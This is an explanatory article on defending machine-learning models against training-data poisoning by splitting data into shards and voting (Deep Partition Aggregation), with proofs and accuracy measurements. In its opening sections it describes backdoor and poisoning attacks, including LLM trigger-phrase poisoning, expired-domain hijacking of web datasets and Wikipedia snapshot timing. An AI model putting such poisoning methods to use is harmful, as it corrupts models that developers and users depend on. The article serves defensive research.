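# Splitting training data to limit poisoning, and what it costs large neural networks in accuracy

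## How does splitting the training data limit a poisoning attack?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker inserts, removes or alters examples before training begins, and the finished model behaves in ways its developers didn't intend. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) traces the first known case to 2006, when researchers misled a program that wrote signatures for recognising computer worms. In a 2008 attack on spam filters, the attackers fed a filter spam padded with words from ordinary email, and the filter began to block ordinary email.

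Attacks like these make a model worse overall, and developers usually notice the drop in measured accuracy. Other attacks affect only certain inputs. A targeted attack changes the model's answer on a few inputs chosen by the attacker. A backdoor attack plants a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In the first backdoor attack, published in 2017 and called BadNets, Gu and colleagues used a small patch as the trigger. They pasted it onto some of the training images and relabelled those images as one target class. The resulting classifier assigned any picture with the patch to that class.

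Language models are vulnerable to the same attack. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on text that included planted documents, in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when there were 250 planted documents, but not when there were 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

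One defence splits the training set into disjoint parts, called shards, trains a separate model on each shard, and returns the answer that gets the most votes among the models. Each planted example goes into only one shard, so it can change at most one vote. If an answer leads by many votes, a known number of planted examples provably cannot change it. This guarantee holds for any kind of tampering with the data. But each model learns from only a small part of the data, which is a drawback for large neural networks because they need a great deal of it.

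### Why developers cannot simply check the data

A careful team could read every example in a dataset of a few thousand, but web datasets contain billions. The maintainers of LAION-5B, a dataset for training image models, distribute only a list of five billion image addresses with captions. Anyone who trains on it has to download the images, often years after the maintainers made the list.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that an attacker can exploit that delay. Domain names expire, and whoever buys an expired one controls what its old image addresses return. The researchers checked ten such datasets for expired domains that were for sale. For $60 they could have taken control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a smaller dataset of the same family, and $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images, depending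 on the dataset. They also described an attack on Wikipedia, where official snapshots are made by copying the articles in a predictable order. A vandal can time an edit to land just before the page is copied, and the edit stays in the snapshot even if a moderator reverts it minutes later.

The maintainers of six of the ten datasets responded by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, which lets later users detect whether a picture has changed. This check also rejects harmlessly resized pictures, and it doesn't help if a picture was malicious from the start. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a dataset of this scale. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* reports that people now openly try to spoil the data that chatbots learn from, but also that AI companies filter their data heavily before training.

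Filtering is the obvious alternative to reading all the data, but its record is mixed. NIST notes that filters work better when the attacker controls a fairly large part of the data and worse against stealthy attacks. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) explains that a well-made poisoned example looks statistically ordinary, so anomaly detectors miss it. Filters also tend to remove a lot of clean data along with the poison, according to *SAGE* (2026), which proposes its own filter. Filters that compare the suspect data with a small set of verified clean examples are fragile too. *SAGE* cites tests of five such filters in which performance collapsed even when poison made up less than 1% of the verified set. One of them did worse than guessing when a single image among 100 was bad. Knowing how the attack works doesn't necessarily help either. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026),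 Draganov, Dur and colleagues built poisoned fine-tuning data that survived 11 defences of this kind, including one in which another model paraphrased every example.

Splitting the data limits the harm each bad example can do, so the defender can accept that some may be present without having to detect them.

### What the attacker may do

The standard defence of this kind is Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), which Levine and Feizi (2020) introduced for image classifiers. They assume an attacker can insert any examples into the training set, with any labels, and remove any existing ones. The only limit is on how many examples the attacker inserts or removes. The attack size is the number inserted plus the number removed, which equals the size of the symmetric difference between the clean and poisoned training sets.

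Altering a training example counts as two changes, because it removes the original and inserts a new version. The size of the alteration doesn't matter, so changing every pixel in an image counts the same as changing one.

The defence does not rely on secrecy. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026), which extends the method to language models, assumes the attacker knows the architecture, the full dataset, the order of training and all the settings. However, the attacker can change only the data. NIST lists control over a model's parameters and control over its source code as separate capabilities, and splitting the data gives no protection against someone who can edit the training program.

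### Deep Partition Aggregation, step by step

To assign training examples to shards, the defender picks the number of shards, k, and a hash function, which is a fixed rule that turns an example into a whole number. Levine and Feizi add up an image's pixel values, divide the sum by k and use the remainder as the shard number. Almost any rule would work as long as it spreads the examples fairly evenly and each example's shard depends only on that example.

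That last condition is easy to break by accident. Suppose the defender assigned images in file order, with the first going to shard 1, the second to shard 2 and so on. An attacker who added one image at the start of the file would push every later image into the next shard, changing all the shards and all the models trained on them. Sorting the images first has the same flaw, since an inserted image shifts everything sorted after it. If a hash of each image determines its shard, an inserted image goes to one shard and the other images stay where they were.

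An attacker who knows the rule can choose which shards to poison by designing images whose pixel values add up to the right totals. The guarantee already assumes that the attacker chooses the shards where poisoning does the most damage.

The defender trains one base model on each shard. Each model must depend only on the contents of its shard, so that a shard the attacker has not touched yields exactly the same model as it would without the attack. Neural network training normally starts from random values and runs through the examples in random order, so two runs on identical data give slightly different networks. Levine and Feizi remove this variation by sorting each shard's images by pixel value before training and fixing the seed of the random-number generator. They give each base model a different seed, its shard number, which makes the models' outputs less alike and made the vote slightly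 more accurate in most of their experiments.

Preprocessing can also leak information between shards. Image classifiers usually rescale their inputs using the average and spread of brightness in the training images. The code that Levine and Feizi started from computed those two figures over the entire training set, even when it trained on a small part of it. One planted image would have slightly influenced every base model, and the proof would no longer have applied, so they recomputed the figures separately for each shard.

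To classify a new input, the defender runs all k base models on it and returns the class with the most votes, even if that class lacks a majority. If two classes tie, the one with the lower class index wins. Any fixed tie-breaking rule would work, but the defender needs one because the certificate depends on knowing exactly when the winner changes.

Voting among models is much older than DPA, and researchers had already tried it against poisoning, but they had no proof that it worked. In the classical methods, each model draws its own random sample from the whole training set, so the same example can appear in many samples. Levine and Feizi point out that one standard recommendation for accuracy is to give every model half of the data. A poisoned example would then reach about half of the models, instead of the one model it reaches when the shards are disjoint.

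### The certificate and its proof

A certificate is a proof that a given prediction cannot change under any attack up to a stated size, and the largest size it covers is the prediction's certified radius. The defender can read the radius off the vote count. Write n(c) for the number of votes that the winning class c received. For every other class, take its votes and add 1 if its index is lower than c, because such a class would win a tie. Let R be the largest of these adjusted totals. Then

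radius = floor( (n(c) − R) / 2 ),

where "floor" means rounding down to a whole number.

The proof follows the attack from the data to the vote. Take an attack of size r.

1. Each inserted or removed example belongs to one shard, which its hash determines. At most r shards therefore have different contents after the attack.
2. Training is deterministic, so a shard with the same contents gives the same base model. At most r base models differ.
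3. Each base model casts one vote on the input, so at most r votes differ. The winner loses at most r votes, and any one rival gains at most r.
4. The gap between the winner and that rival therefore shrinks by at most 2r. The full 2r happens only if every changed vote moves straight from the winner to the rival. A vote that the rival takes from some third class closes the gap by one.
5. The winner stays ahead, counting ties, as long as n(c) − r is at least R + r. Solving for r gives r ≤ (n(c) − R) / 2, and since r is a whole number, the right-hand side can be rounded down.

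These steps hold whatever the planted examples look like and however the base models work. They assume that if a shard changes by even one example, the attacker can choose its base model's vote. This is usually too pessimistic, since one odd picture among 200 may well leave the vote unchanged. The radius is therefore a lower bound. An attack of that size certainly fails, and a larger one may or may not succeed.

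CIFAR-10 is a standard set of 50,000 training pictures in ten classes, numbered from 0 to 9. Class 3 is cats and class 5 is dogs. Suppose the defender uses 250 shards, and for a new picture 140 base models vote for class 3, 70 vote for class 5, and the other 40 votes are scattered. Class 5 would lose a tie with class 3 because it has the higher index, so nothing is added to its total. The radius is (140 − 70) / 2 = 35. If the attacker uses 35 insertions as effectively as possible, the count becomes 105 to 105 and class 3 wins the tie. A 36th insertion could make the count 104 to 106, and class 5 would win.

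If the runner-up is instead class 1, again with 70 votes, it would win a tie, so its adjusted total is 71, and (140 − 71) / 2 = 34.5 rounds down to 34. After 34 changed votes, the count is 106 to 104. One more would make it 105 each, and the tie would change the prediction from cat to car.

If the attacker alters existing pictures, each one counts twice, because changing the pixels may move a picture from one shard to another and so affect two base models. A radius of 35 therefore covers 17 altered pictures. If the attacker changes only the label, the picture stays in its shard and affects one vote, because this hash adds up pixels and ignores labels. The same count of 140 to 70 therefore withstands 35 changed labels.

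The guarantee holds even if the defender's training data is already poisoned, as Ghitu and Wicker stress. Levine and Feizi state their theorem for a clean training set that an attacker then poisons, but the attack size between two datasets is the same in either direction, so the theorem also applies from the poisoned set to the clean one. For example, a defender might train on the suspect data, count the votes and find a radius of 35. If the attacker inserted and removed no more than 35 examples in total, then the same class would have won the vote among base models trained on the clean data.

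### Backdoors, and what a certificate leaves open

The proof also covers backdoors, although triggers don't appear in it. Each certificate applies to a single input, which can be any picture, including one with a trigger on it. Suppose the base models' vote is "cat" for a picture of a cat with a yellow patch in the corner, and the radius is 35. Then no attack of size 35 or less could have changed that answer, even one designed to make yellow patches a trigger.

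Splitting the data protects against a trigger only if the trigger fails on models trained on clean data, a condition that *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) makes explicit. Some patches fool even an unpoisoned classifier. A certificate guarantees that the prediction matches what clean training would have produced, so if clean training would have produced the wrong answer for the patched image, the certificate holds and the image is still misclassified. Such a patch attacks only the input and needs a different defence.

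The certificate also applies only to the picture it was computed for. A large radius for the plain photograph of the cat does not carry over to the same photograph with a patch added, because the base models may vote quite differently on it. The defender has to count the votes again for each input. If poisoning changed the answer on some input, the theorem guarantees that the attack was larger than the radius computed for that answer, so a small backdoor attack cannot change an answer and leave it with a large radius.

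A certified prediction can still be wrong. Suppose the picture in the example above actually shows a dog. The 140 base models that voted for "cat" are wrong, and the certificate proves only that the prediction would still be "cat" after any attack of size 35.

For this reason researchers report two figures. Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs that the method classifies correctly when the training data is not poisoned. Certified accuracy at a given attack size is the share that it classifies correctly and certifies against attacks of that size. Suppose a method gets 56 of 100 test pictures right, and 40 of those 56 have a radius of at least 10. Its clean accuracy is 56%, and its certified accuracy at attack size 10 is 40%. Certified accuracy equals clean accuracy at attack size zero and never rises as the attack size grows, so a method with poor clean accuracy cannot have good certified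 accuracy.

Certified accuracy is also cautious because, as Levine and Feizi point out, it is calculated as if the attacker could plant a different set of examples, up to the full size limit, for each test picture. A real attacker has to use one set for all the targets. Against any single attack of size 10, the method in this example would therefore classify at least 40 of the 100 pictures correctly, and possibly more.

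Under some earlier guarantees against poisoning, a model's overall accuracy would probably stay above some level if the test data and the clean training data came from the same distribution. DPA's certificate is deterministic, applies to an individual prediction, and makes no assumption about where the data came from. This is more useful to someone worried about a targeted attack, because a model can be 99% accurate overall and still be wrong on the input the attacker cares about.

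### More shards, less data in each

The formula for the radius also shows that a defender who wants a large radius needs many shards. Even if all k votes go to the same class, the radius is at most k/2. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) states the theorem in shares of the vote. One inserted or removed example can narrow the winner's lead by at most 2/k of the vote. With 250 shards that is 0.8 percentage points. With 10 shards it is 20 points, so five well-placed examples could overturn even a unanimous decision if the rival wins ties.

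The training set, though, has a fixed number of examples, N. Split k ways, it gives each base model about N/k of them. Multiply the two quantities and k cancels:

radius × shard size ≤ (k/2) × (N/k) = N/2.

The defender can choose where to stand on this curve and cannot get above it by changing k. For CIFAR-10, with its 50,000 training pictures, the choices look like this:

| Shards | Pictures per shard | Pictures per class in each shard | Largest possible radius |
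|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 100 | 25 |
| 250 | 200 | 20 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 5 | 500 |

In every row, the number of pictures per shard multiplied by the largest radius is 25,000. With 250 shards, each base model has to learn to recognize cats from about 20 pictures of them.

The last column is also an upper limit that real votes rarely reach. A radius of 125 requires all 250 base models to agree, and base models trained on 20 pictures per class disagree a lot. In the worked example, the winner led by 70 votes out of 250, and the radius was 35. Adding shards raises the limit but also weakens the base models, which scatters their votes and narrows the lead, so the radius can shrink overall. When Levine and Feizi went from 50 shards to 250 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 70% to 56%, and the largest attack size at which they could still certify half of the test pictures fell from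 nine to five. Letting the shards overlap, as Wang and colleagues do, gives somewhat larger certificates, but each base model still learns from about 1/k of the data.

As a fraction of the dataset, the radius is at most 1/(2s), where s is the number of examples per shard. With 200 examples per shard, that is 0.25%, whether the dataset holds 50,000 examples or 50 million. Adding data at the same shard size creates more shards, which protects against a larger number of planted examples but not a larger percentage.

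Evidence from Souly and colleagues suggests that attackers need a certain number of poisoned examples, rather than a certain percentage of the training data. In their experiments, 250 documents worked about equally well against models whose training sets differed in size by a factor of more than 20. That is worrying for anyone who trains a single model on all the data, but it helps a defender who splits the data. A certificate against 250 inserted documents needs at least 500 shards regardless of the dataset's size, so each shard can hold more data as the dataset grows.

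Some attacks are harder to certify against because they involve more examples. Carlini and colleagues estimated that controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M would cost $60. That means swapping about 40,000 pictures. Each swap counts as two changes, so a certificate would need at least 160,000 shards, with about 2,500 pictures in each. In experiments by Draganov and colleagues, the attack's success depended on the percentage of the data that was poisoned. Their poison was as potent with 2,000 bad examples in a set of 5,000 as with 4,000 in a set of 10,000. To certify any prediction against an attacker who supplies 40% of the data, the shards could hold no more than 1.25 examples each on average.

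## How much accuracy do networks lose when each sees only one shard?

Levine and Feizi measured the loss in accuracy in 2020 on three sets of small images: CIFAR-10, MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits) and the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (39,209 photographs of road signs in 43 classes). Every base model was a Network-in-Network, a fairly small convolutional network.

In the table below, base-model accuracy is the average score of the individual shards' models, and clean accuracy is the score of their vote. The median radius is the largest attack size at which certified accuracy is still at least 50%.

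| Dataset | Shards | Pictures per class in each shard | Base-model accuracy | Clean accuracy | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 5 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 2 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 100 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 20 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 5 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 18 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
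| Traffic signs | 100 | 9 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |

With 3,000 shards on MNIST, each base model sees about two examples of each digit and gets half of the test digits wrong, yet the vote is right 93% of the time. For at least half of the test digits, the vote provably stays correct even after more than 500 insertions into the training data. The best comparable figures are nine insertions for CIFAR-10 and 20 for traffic signs. No such figure exists for CIFAR-10 with 1,000 shards, because the vote gets fewer than half of the pictures right even without an attack.

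Much of the accuracy gap between MNIST and CIFAR-10 comes from the difficulty of the task. Splitting MNIST into 1,200 shards or CIFAR-10 into 1,000 gives each base model 50 images, about five per class. The MNIST models reach 77% accuracy and the CIFAR-10 models 23%, compared with 10% for guessing. MNIST's handwritten digits are centred, similar in size and drawn on a plain background, so a few examples cover most of the variation, while two CIFAR-10 photographs of dogs may have almost nothing in common at the pixel level.

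The number of examples per class matters too, as the traffic signs show. Signs follow standard designs, and 18 photographs per class are enough for a base model to reach 74% accuracy. Halving the number of photographs also halves its accuracy. Levine and Feizi suspected the lighting, which varies widely in this dataset. In a small shard, some classes may have no photographs taken in the dark, or none in bright sun. They tested this with histogram equalization, a standard way to even out brightness and contrast. With 50 shards, it raised base-model accuracy from 74% to 81% and clean accuracy from 89.20% to 91.84%. The improvement was much larger with 100 shards, as expected if small shards were missing some lighting conditions.

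More shards raised the median radius only on MNIST, and only slightly. Going from 1,200 shards to 3,000 raised the largest possible radius from 600 to 1,500, but the median rose only from 448 to 509. On traffic signs, doubling the shards doubled the largest possible radius to 50 but cut the median from 20 to 4.

A small part of the loss comes from the hash function, which makes some shards larger than others. A model usually loses more accuracy from having ten fewer examples than it gains from having ten more, so uneven shards lower the average. Levine and Feizi measured this effect in a variant of their method for attacks that alter only labels, where the defender can safely split the images evenly. Even shards raised base-model accuracy by two to three points on MNIST and by at most half a point on CIFAR-10, but the accuracy of the vote hardly changed on either dataset.

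### ImageNet, with 1,000 classes

These experiments compare different numbers of shards, but not against a single network trained on all the data. Wang and Feizi added that baseline in 2023 on a much larger dataset, ImageNet, which has 1,281,167 training pictures in 1,000 classes. They used a version shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, which takes less computation to train on but is harder to classify, and tested on 50,000 further pictures. Their network was a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier with 50 layers.

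Top-1 accuracy counts an answer as correct only if the first choice is right. Top-100 accuracy accepts the right class anywhere among 100 choices.

| Shards | Largest possible radius | Pictures per class in each shard | Top-1, one base model | Top-1, vote | Top-100, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,281 | 52.53% | 52.53% | 97.03% |
| 3 | 1 | 427 | 32.88% | 35.92% | 92.70% |
| 4 | 2 | 320 | 24.02% | 32.06% | 91.95% |
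| 7 | 3 | 183 | 18.56% | 25.96% | 88.72% |
| 9 | 4 | 142 | 15.40% | 23.57% | 86.85% |
| 16 | 8 | 80 | 10.93% | 18.29% | 83.17% |

With three shards, a unanimous vote survives one changed vote, so the certificate can cover one inserted picture. Top-1 accuracy falls by 16.61 points, nearly a third of the single network's accuracy. With 16 shards it falls by 34.24 points, about two thirds, and the certificate can never cover more than eight inserted pictures out of 1.28 million. For 999 of the 1,000 classes the limit is seven, because a class with a lower index would win a tie. None of these ensembles reaches 50% top-1 accuracy, so none could certify half of the test pictures against even one inserted picture.

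The number of examples per class explains only part of this. With 16 shards, each ImageNet base model has about 80 pictures per class and gets 11% right, while a CIFAR-10 model with 50 shards has 100 per class and gets 56% right. An ImageNet model has to tell 1,000 classes apart, including more than a hundred breeds of dog, and 80 pictures of each are not enough to learn such fine differences.

Top-100 accuracy falls much less, from 97.03% to 83.17% with 16 shards. Wang and Feizi treat longer lists as easier tasks, and conclude that splitting reduces accuracy only a little on coarse tasks even when it reduces it a lot on fine ones. This is probably right as a general tendency, but the top-100 figures are weaker evidence for it than they look, because the error rate rises more than fivefold, from about 3% to 17%. Listing 100 candidate classes also differs from sorting into ten broad categories,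 and few applications could use such a list.

### How much of the loss comes from the smaller shards?

The base models in this experiment saw less data than the single network, and they were also narrower and trained for fewer steps.

The width of a network is roughly the number of features it computes in each layer. Most of a layer's computation is proportional to its input width times its output width, so halving the width everywhere cuts the computation to about a quarter. Wang and Feizi therefore divided the width by the square root of the number of shards, k, so that the k narrow networks together need about as much computation as the original one. The single network had a base width of 128, while the base models had a width of 64 with four shards and 32 with 16.

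Narrower networks are usually less accurate, but the effect of width alone is known only for four shards. A network of width 64 trained on all of ImageNet scored 50.72%, 1.81 points below the network of width 128. The vote over four base models of width 64 scored 20.47 points below the width-128 network, so narrowing accounts for about two of the 20 points lost. No such comparison exists for 16 shards, because nobody trained a network of width 32 on the full dataset. The effect would probably be larger there, since the penalty seems to grow as networks get narrower. Going from width 256 to 128 lowered accuracy by one point, and going from 128 to 64 lowered it by nearly two.

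The number of training steps is harder to account for. Every network trained for 20 epochs, or 20 passes through its own data. The single network therefore processed about 25.6 million pictures, counting repeats. A base model with a sixteenth of the data processed only 1.6 million and, with the same batch size, made a sixteenth as many updates to its parameters. Wang and Feizi chose a training schedule under which networks converge on ImageNet in 20 epochs instead of the usual 100, but that result comes from training on the full 1.28 million pictures, so some of the base models may have stopped training too early.

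The effects of less data and less training could be separated by training the base models for as many steps as the single network, or by training the single network on all the data for only a sixteenth of the steps. The experiment includes neither test. More steps might recover some accuracy, though the base model would see the same 80 pictures per class over and over. The loss of about 18 points that remains at four shards after allowing for width therefore combines both effects, minus whatever accuracy the vote recovers.

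### Training and prediction time

With narrower base models, total training time went down even though many networks were trained. Wang and Feizi give these figures for one graphics card. Prediction time is for all 50,000 test pictures, in batches of 512.

| Shards | Total training time | Training time per model | Prediction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 hours | 5.3 hours | 13.6 seconds |
| 3 | 3.7 hours | 1.2 hours | 26.6 seconds |
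| 4 | 3.3 hours | 0.8 hours | 29.9 seconds |
| 7 | 3.0 hours | 0.4 hours | 44.7 seconds |
| 9 | 2.9 hours | 0.3 hours | 56.0 seconds |
| 16 | 2.9 hours | 0.2 hours | 77.9 seconds |

The total falls because each picture still passes through only one network per epoch, and that network is now smaller. For prediction, every picture must pass through all k networks. Predicting with 16 narrow networks took nearly six times as long as with one wide network, and eight times as long with smaller batches of 128. The times would have been equal if width scaling worked perfectly.

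The reason is that the computation in some parts of a network doesn't shrink with the square of its width. One is the last layer, which turns features into scores for the 1,000 classes. Its output always has 1,000 entries, so a network a quarter as wide needs a quarter of the computation there, and 16 such networks need four times as much as the original. A task with fewer classes would add less extra computation.

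Levine and Feizi kept the same architecture for every number of shards instead of narrowing it, so prediction with k shards takes k times as much computation as with one network. Training one CIFAR-10 base model took them 1.49 minutes with 50 shards and 0.30 minutes with 1,000. On a single graphics card, training all the base models would therefore take about 75 minutes with 50 shards and five hours with 1,000. The base models don't depend on one another, so a defender with many cards can train them at the same time. Even so, *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) lists the number of networks to train as one reason very fine partitions don't scale.

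### Estimating how many shards a dataset allows

Wang and Feizi propose a rule of thumb for choosing the number of shards. It rests on sample complexity, the number of clean examples a learning method needs to reach a given accuracy:

usable number of shards ≈ dataset size / sample complexity.

If a network needs 10,000 examples to reach the accuracy the defender wants, a dataset of 200,000 examples allows about 20 shards. Each base model then reaches that accuracy on its own, and the vote should be at least as accurate.

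The sample complexity of a real task is rarely known in advance, but the defender can estimate how many shards to use without building an ensemble. They pick a target accuracy and a number of shards k, train one model on a random 1/k of the data, and test it. If the model comes close to the target, they can use k shards. If it falls short, they try again with a larger fraction. Each test takes little training time. On ImageNet, one base model for 16 shards took 0.2 hours to train, compared with 2.9 hours for all 16 and 5.3 hours for the single network.

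Suppose the target on ImageNet is a top-100 accuracy of 90%. One model trained on a third of the data scored 90.92%, and one trained on a quarter scored 85.71%, so the rule allows three shards. The vote scored 91.95% with four shards and 88.72% with seven, so the actual limit is between four and six. If the target is to keep the single network's top-1 accuracy, the rule allows no splitting, since a model trained on a third of the data scored only 32.88%.

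Wang and Feizi call the estimate pessimistic because it ignores whatever voting adds. They still find it acceptable because, in their tables, when the vote was accurate, it was only slightly more accurate than one base model. With three shards, for example, voting raised top-100 accuracy by less than two points. They conclude that an accurate vote needs decent base models in practice, even though many poor but varied ones could produce an accurate vote in theory.

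MNIST is a clear exception. With 1,200 shards, the base models scored 77%, but their vote scored 96%. A defender who wanted 95% accuracy and tested only one base model would have rejected this ensemble, even though it met the target and had a median radius of 448. A defender can therefore accept a number of shards if one base model is accurate enough, because the ensemble almost certainly will be too, but otherwise has to train at least part of the ensemble to find out.

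The rule also gives an idea of how much data a large ensemble would need. If one network needs all 1.28 million ImageNet pictures to reach 52.53% accuracy, an ensemble of 16 such networks needs about 20 million. Certifying against 250 insertions requires 500 shards, which would take about 640 million labelled pictures to match one unprotected network trained on 1.28 million.

### Independent evidence from machine unlearning

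Researchers have split training data in almost the same way to make it easier to remove a person's data from a model. Under privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask a company to erase their data, and a model trained on that data may have memorized some of it. Retraining the whole model after each request would be very expensive. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran et al., 2019) proposed a method called SISA ("sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated"). Like DPA, it trains one model per shard and usually takes a majority vote. When someone asks for deletion, the company retrains only the model whose shard contained that person's data.

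SISA also trains each model on its shard in slices and saves a copy of the model before each new slice, so that retraining can start from the last copy not trained on the deleted example. Slicing did not reduce accuracy as long as total training time stayed the same, so any loss comes from the sharding.

Bourtoule and colleagues found that splitting the data into 20 shards lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points on two simple tasks. One used Purchase, a set of 250,000 shopping records in two classes, and the other used SVHN, about 600,000 pictures of house-number digits. Each shard still held about 6,000 records per class on Purchase and 3,000 pictures per class on SVHN. With more than 20 shards, the loss on simple tasks grew to more than five points.

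Sharding reduced accuracy much more on ImageNet. A single ResNet-50 had a top-1 accuracy of 76.15% on full-size pictures, and sharding lowered that by 18.76 points on average. Top-5 accuracy fell by an average of 16.14 points from 92.87%. Averaging the models' confidence scores instead of counting votes reduced the top-5 loss to 11.77 points, but raised top-1 accuracy by less than two points. On Mini-ImageNet, a subset with 100 classes, the loss was 16.7 points.

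Bourtoule and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to each shard having too few examples per class. A large network can fit a small shard closely and still do badly on new images. In *SAFE Machine Unlearning With Shard Graphs*, Dukler (2023) describes the problem slightly differently, as models trained on separate shards losing the information that examples provide only in combination.

Every SISA model had the same architecture as the single network it replaced, so the large loss on ImageNet occurred without any narrowing. The results also suggest that the 2023 figures may be close to a worst case. With 20 shards, SISA lost 19.45 points of top-5 accuracy on full-size ImageNet, while Wang and Feizi lost 38.46 points with 16 shards on the shrunken pictures. SISA's loss was about half as large even though its shards were slightly smaller. Picture size, network width and training schedule all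 differed between the two experiments, so we can't tell from this comparison which of them caused the gap. The gap is still a reason not to treat a loss of 34 points of top-1 accuracy as fixed for 16 shards.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Newer work shows the same pattern, mostly on small datasets. *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (2026) reports the smallest losses, for SISA with up to 200 shards on three tasks with few classes: predicting income from census records (Adult), forest type from map data (Covertype), and whether a film review is positive (SST-2).

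| Task | 5 shards | 50 shards | 200 shards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 83.30% | 83.32% | 81.91% |
| Covertype | 71.99% | 71.46% | 70.60% |
| SST-2 | 80.73% | 79.82% | 78.56% |

Going from five shards to 200 lowers accuracy by between 1.4 and 2.2 points. The models must have been very small, since with five shards one of them took between six milliseconds and 3.4 seconds to retrain. The results are encouraging for protecting a small classifier, but they provide little evidence about large networks.

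In other applications, accuracy drops with far fewer shards. *A SISA-based Machine Unlearning Framework for Power Transformer Inter-Turn Short-Circuit Fault Localization* (2026) reports nearly 100% accuracy on clean data for a single model and slightly less with two shards. With four shards, accuracy fell to 84% on clean data and 79% on poisoned data. In *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (2026), accuracy also fell as the number of DPA shards rose. The researchers chose 15 shards, which kept accuracy above 80% when a fifth of the data was poisoned. With 15 shards, DPA can certify a prediction against at most seven insertions.

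*Deep Contrastive Unlearning for Language Models* (2025) found that SISA performed consistently worse than the alternatives, both on the training data the model was supposed to keep and on new test data. It attributed this to the smaller amount of data in each shard.

None of these experiments approaches the scale of ImageNet. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) still uses MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 100 to 200 shards, to compare a newer kind of certificate with DPA. As of October 2026, researchers seem to have published no measurements in the past two years from shard models trained from scratch on a dataset larger than ImageNet.

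## Why do large networks lose so much, and why does voting not restore it?

Networks make more errors when they learn from less data, and the errors grow in a fairly regular way. Researchers describe this with a scaling law, a formula that they fit to the results of many training runs. The best-known one is for language models:

L = E + A·P^(−α) + B·D^(−β).

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) in text it hasn't seen. P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model trained on. The other five values come from the fit. E is the minimum loss, which remains because some of any text is unpredictable. The second term is the loss from using too small a model, and the third is the loss from having too little data. The exponent β determines how quickly the third term shrinks as D grows.

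### Estimates of the exponent

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this formula in 2022, in their work on the language model Chinchilla, and estimated β at 0.285. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the fit, estimated it at about 0.37, or 0.45 with five outlying runs included. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue that the true value is one third for all current language models. They derive this value from softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities, and present it as a hypothesis that needs more testing.

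Estimates from other setups vary more. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, found 0.23 to 0.24 for models trained with as much computation as was useful, though each estimate rests on only four dataset sizes. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found about 0.5 for small two-layer networks. They also warn that a fit without the floor E can understate an exponent by more than half, and that the formula often fits worse than separate curves for each model size. For language models, 0.3 is a reasonable working figure, but the estimates are not reliable to the second decimal place.

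For images, Wang and Feizi's ImageNet experiment gives a rough idea of how quickly error grows as training data shrinks. Top-1 error is not useful here because it is already 89% for a base model trained on a sixteenth of the data and cannot rise much further. Top-100 error rises from 3.0% with all the data to 14.3% with a quarter and 27.7% with a sixteenth. This corresponds to a power-law exponent of 0.8 over the whole range and 0.5 between a quarter and a sixteenth. Both exponents are probably higher than they would be if only the amount of data had changed, since the base models were also narrower and trained for fewer steps.

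### What splitting does to the data term

With k shards, each base model trains on D/k tokens instead of D. Its data term is

B·(D/k)^(−β) = k^β · B·D^(−β),

so splitting multiplies the term by k^β. With β = 0.3, 16 shards multiply it by about 2.3 and 500 shards by about 6.5. Other exponents give these factors:

| Exponent β | 16 shards | 500 shards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 (Kim and colleagues) | 1.9 | 4.4 |
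| 0.285 (original Chinchilla fit) | 2.2 | 5.9 |
| 0.33 (Liu and Gore) | 2.5 | 7.9 |
| 0.37 (refit of Chinchilla) | 2.8 | 10.0 |
| 0.5 (two-layer networks) | 4.0 | 22.4 |

A high exponent means that a network normally gains a lot from extra data, so it also loses a lot when a defender splits the data and leaves it with less.

For a given number of shards, splitting multiplies the data term by the same factor whatever the size of the dataset, but the loss rises more when the dataset is small. With the original Chinchilla constants, a model trained on a trillion tokens has a data term of 0.16, on top of a floor of 1.69. Splitting the data into 16 shards raises the term to 0.34, which lowers the probability that the model typically gives to the correct next token by about 17%. With 500 shards, the term is 0.92 and the probability falls by about half. For a dataset of only ten billion tokens,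 the term starts at 0.58 and reaches 3.4 with 500 shards, twice the floor.

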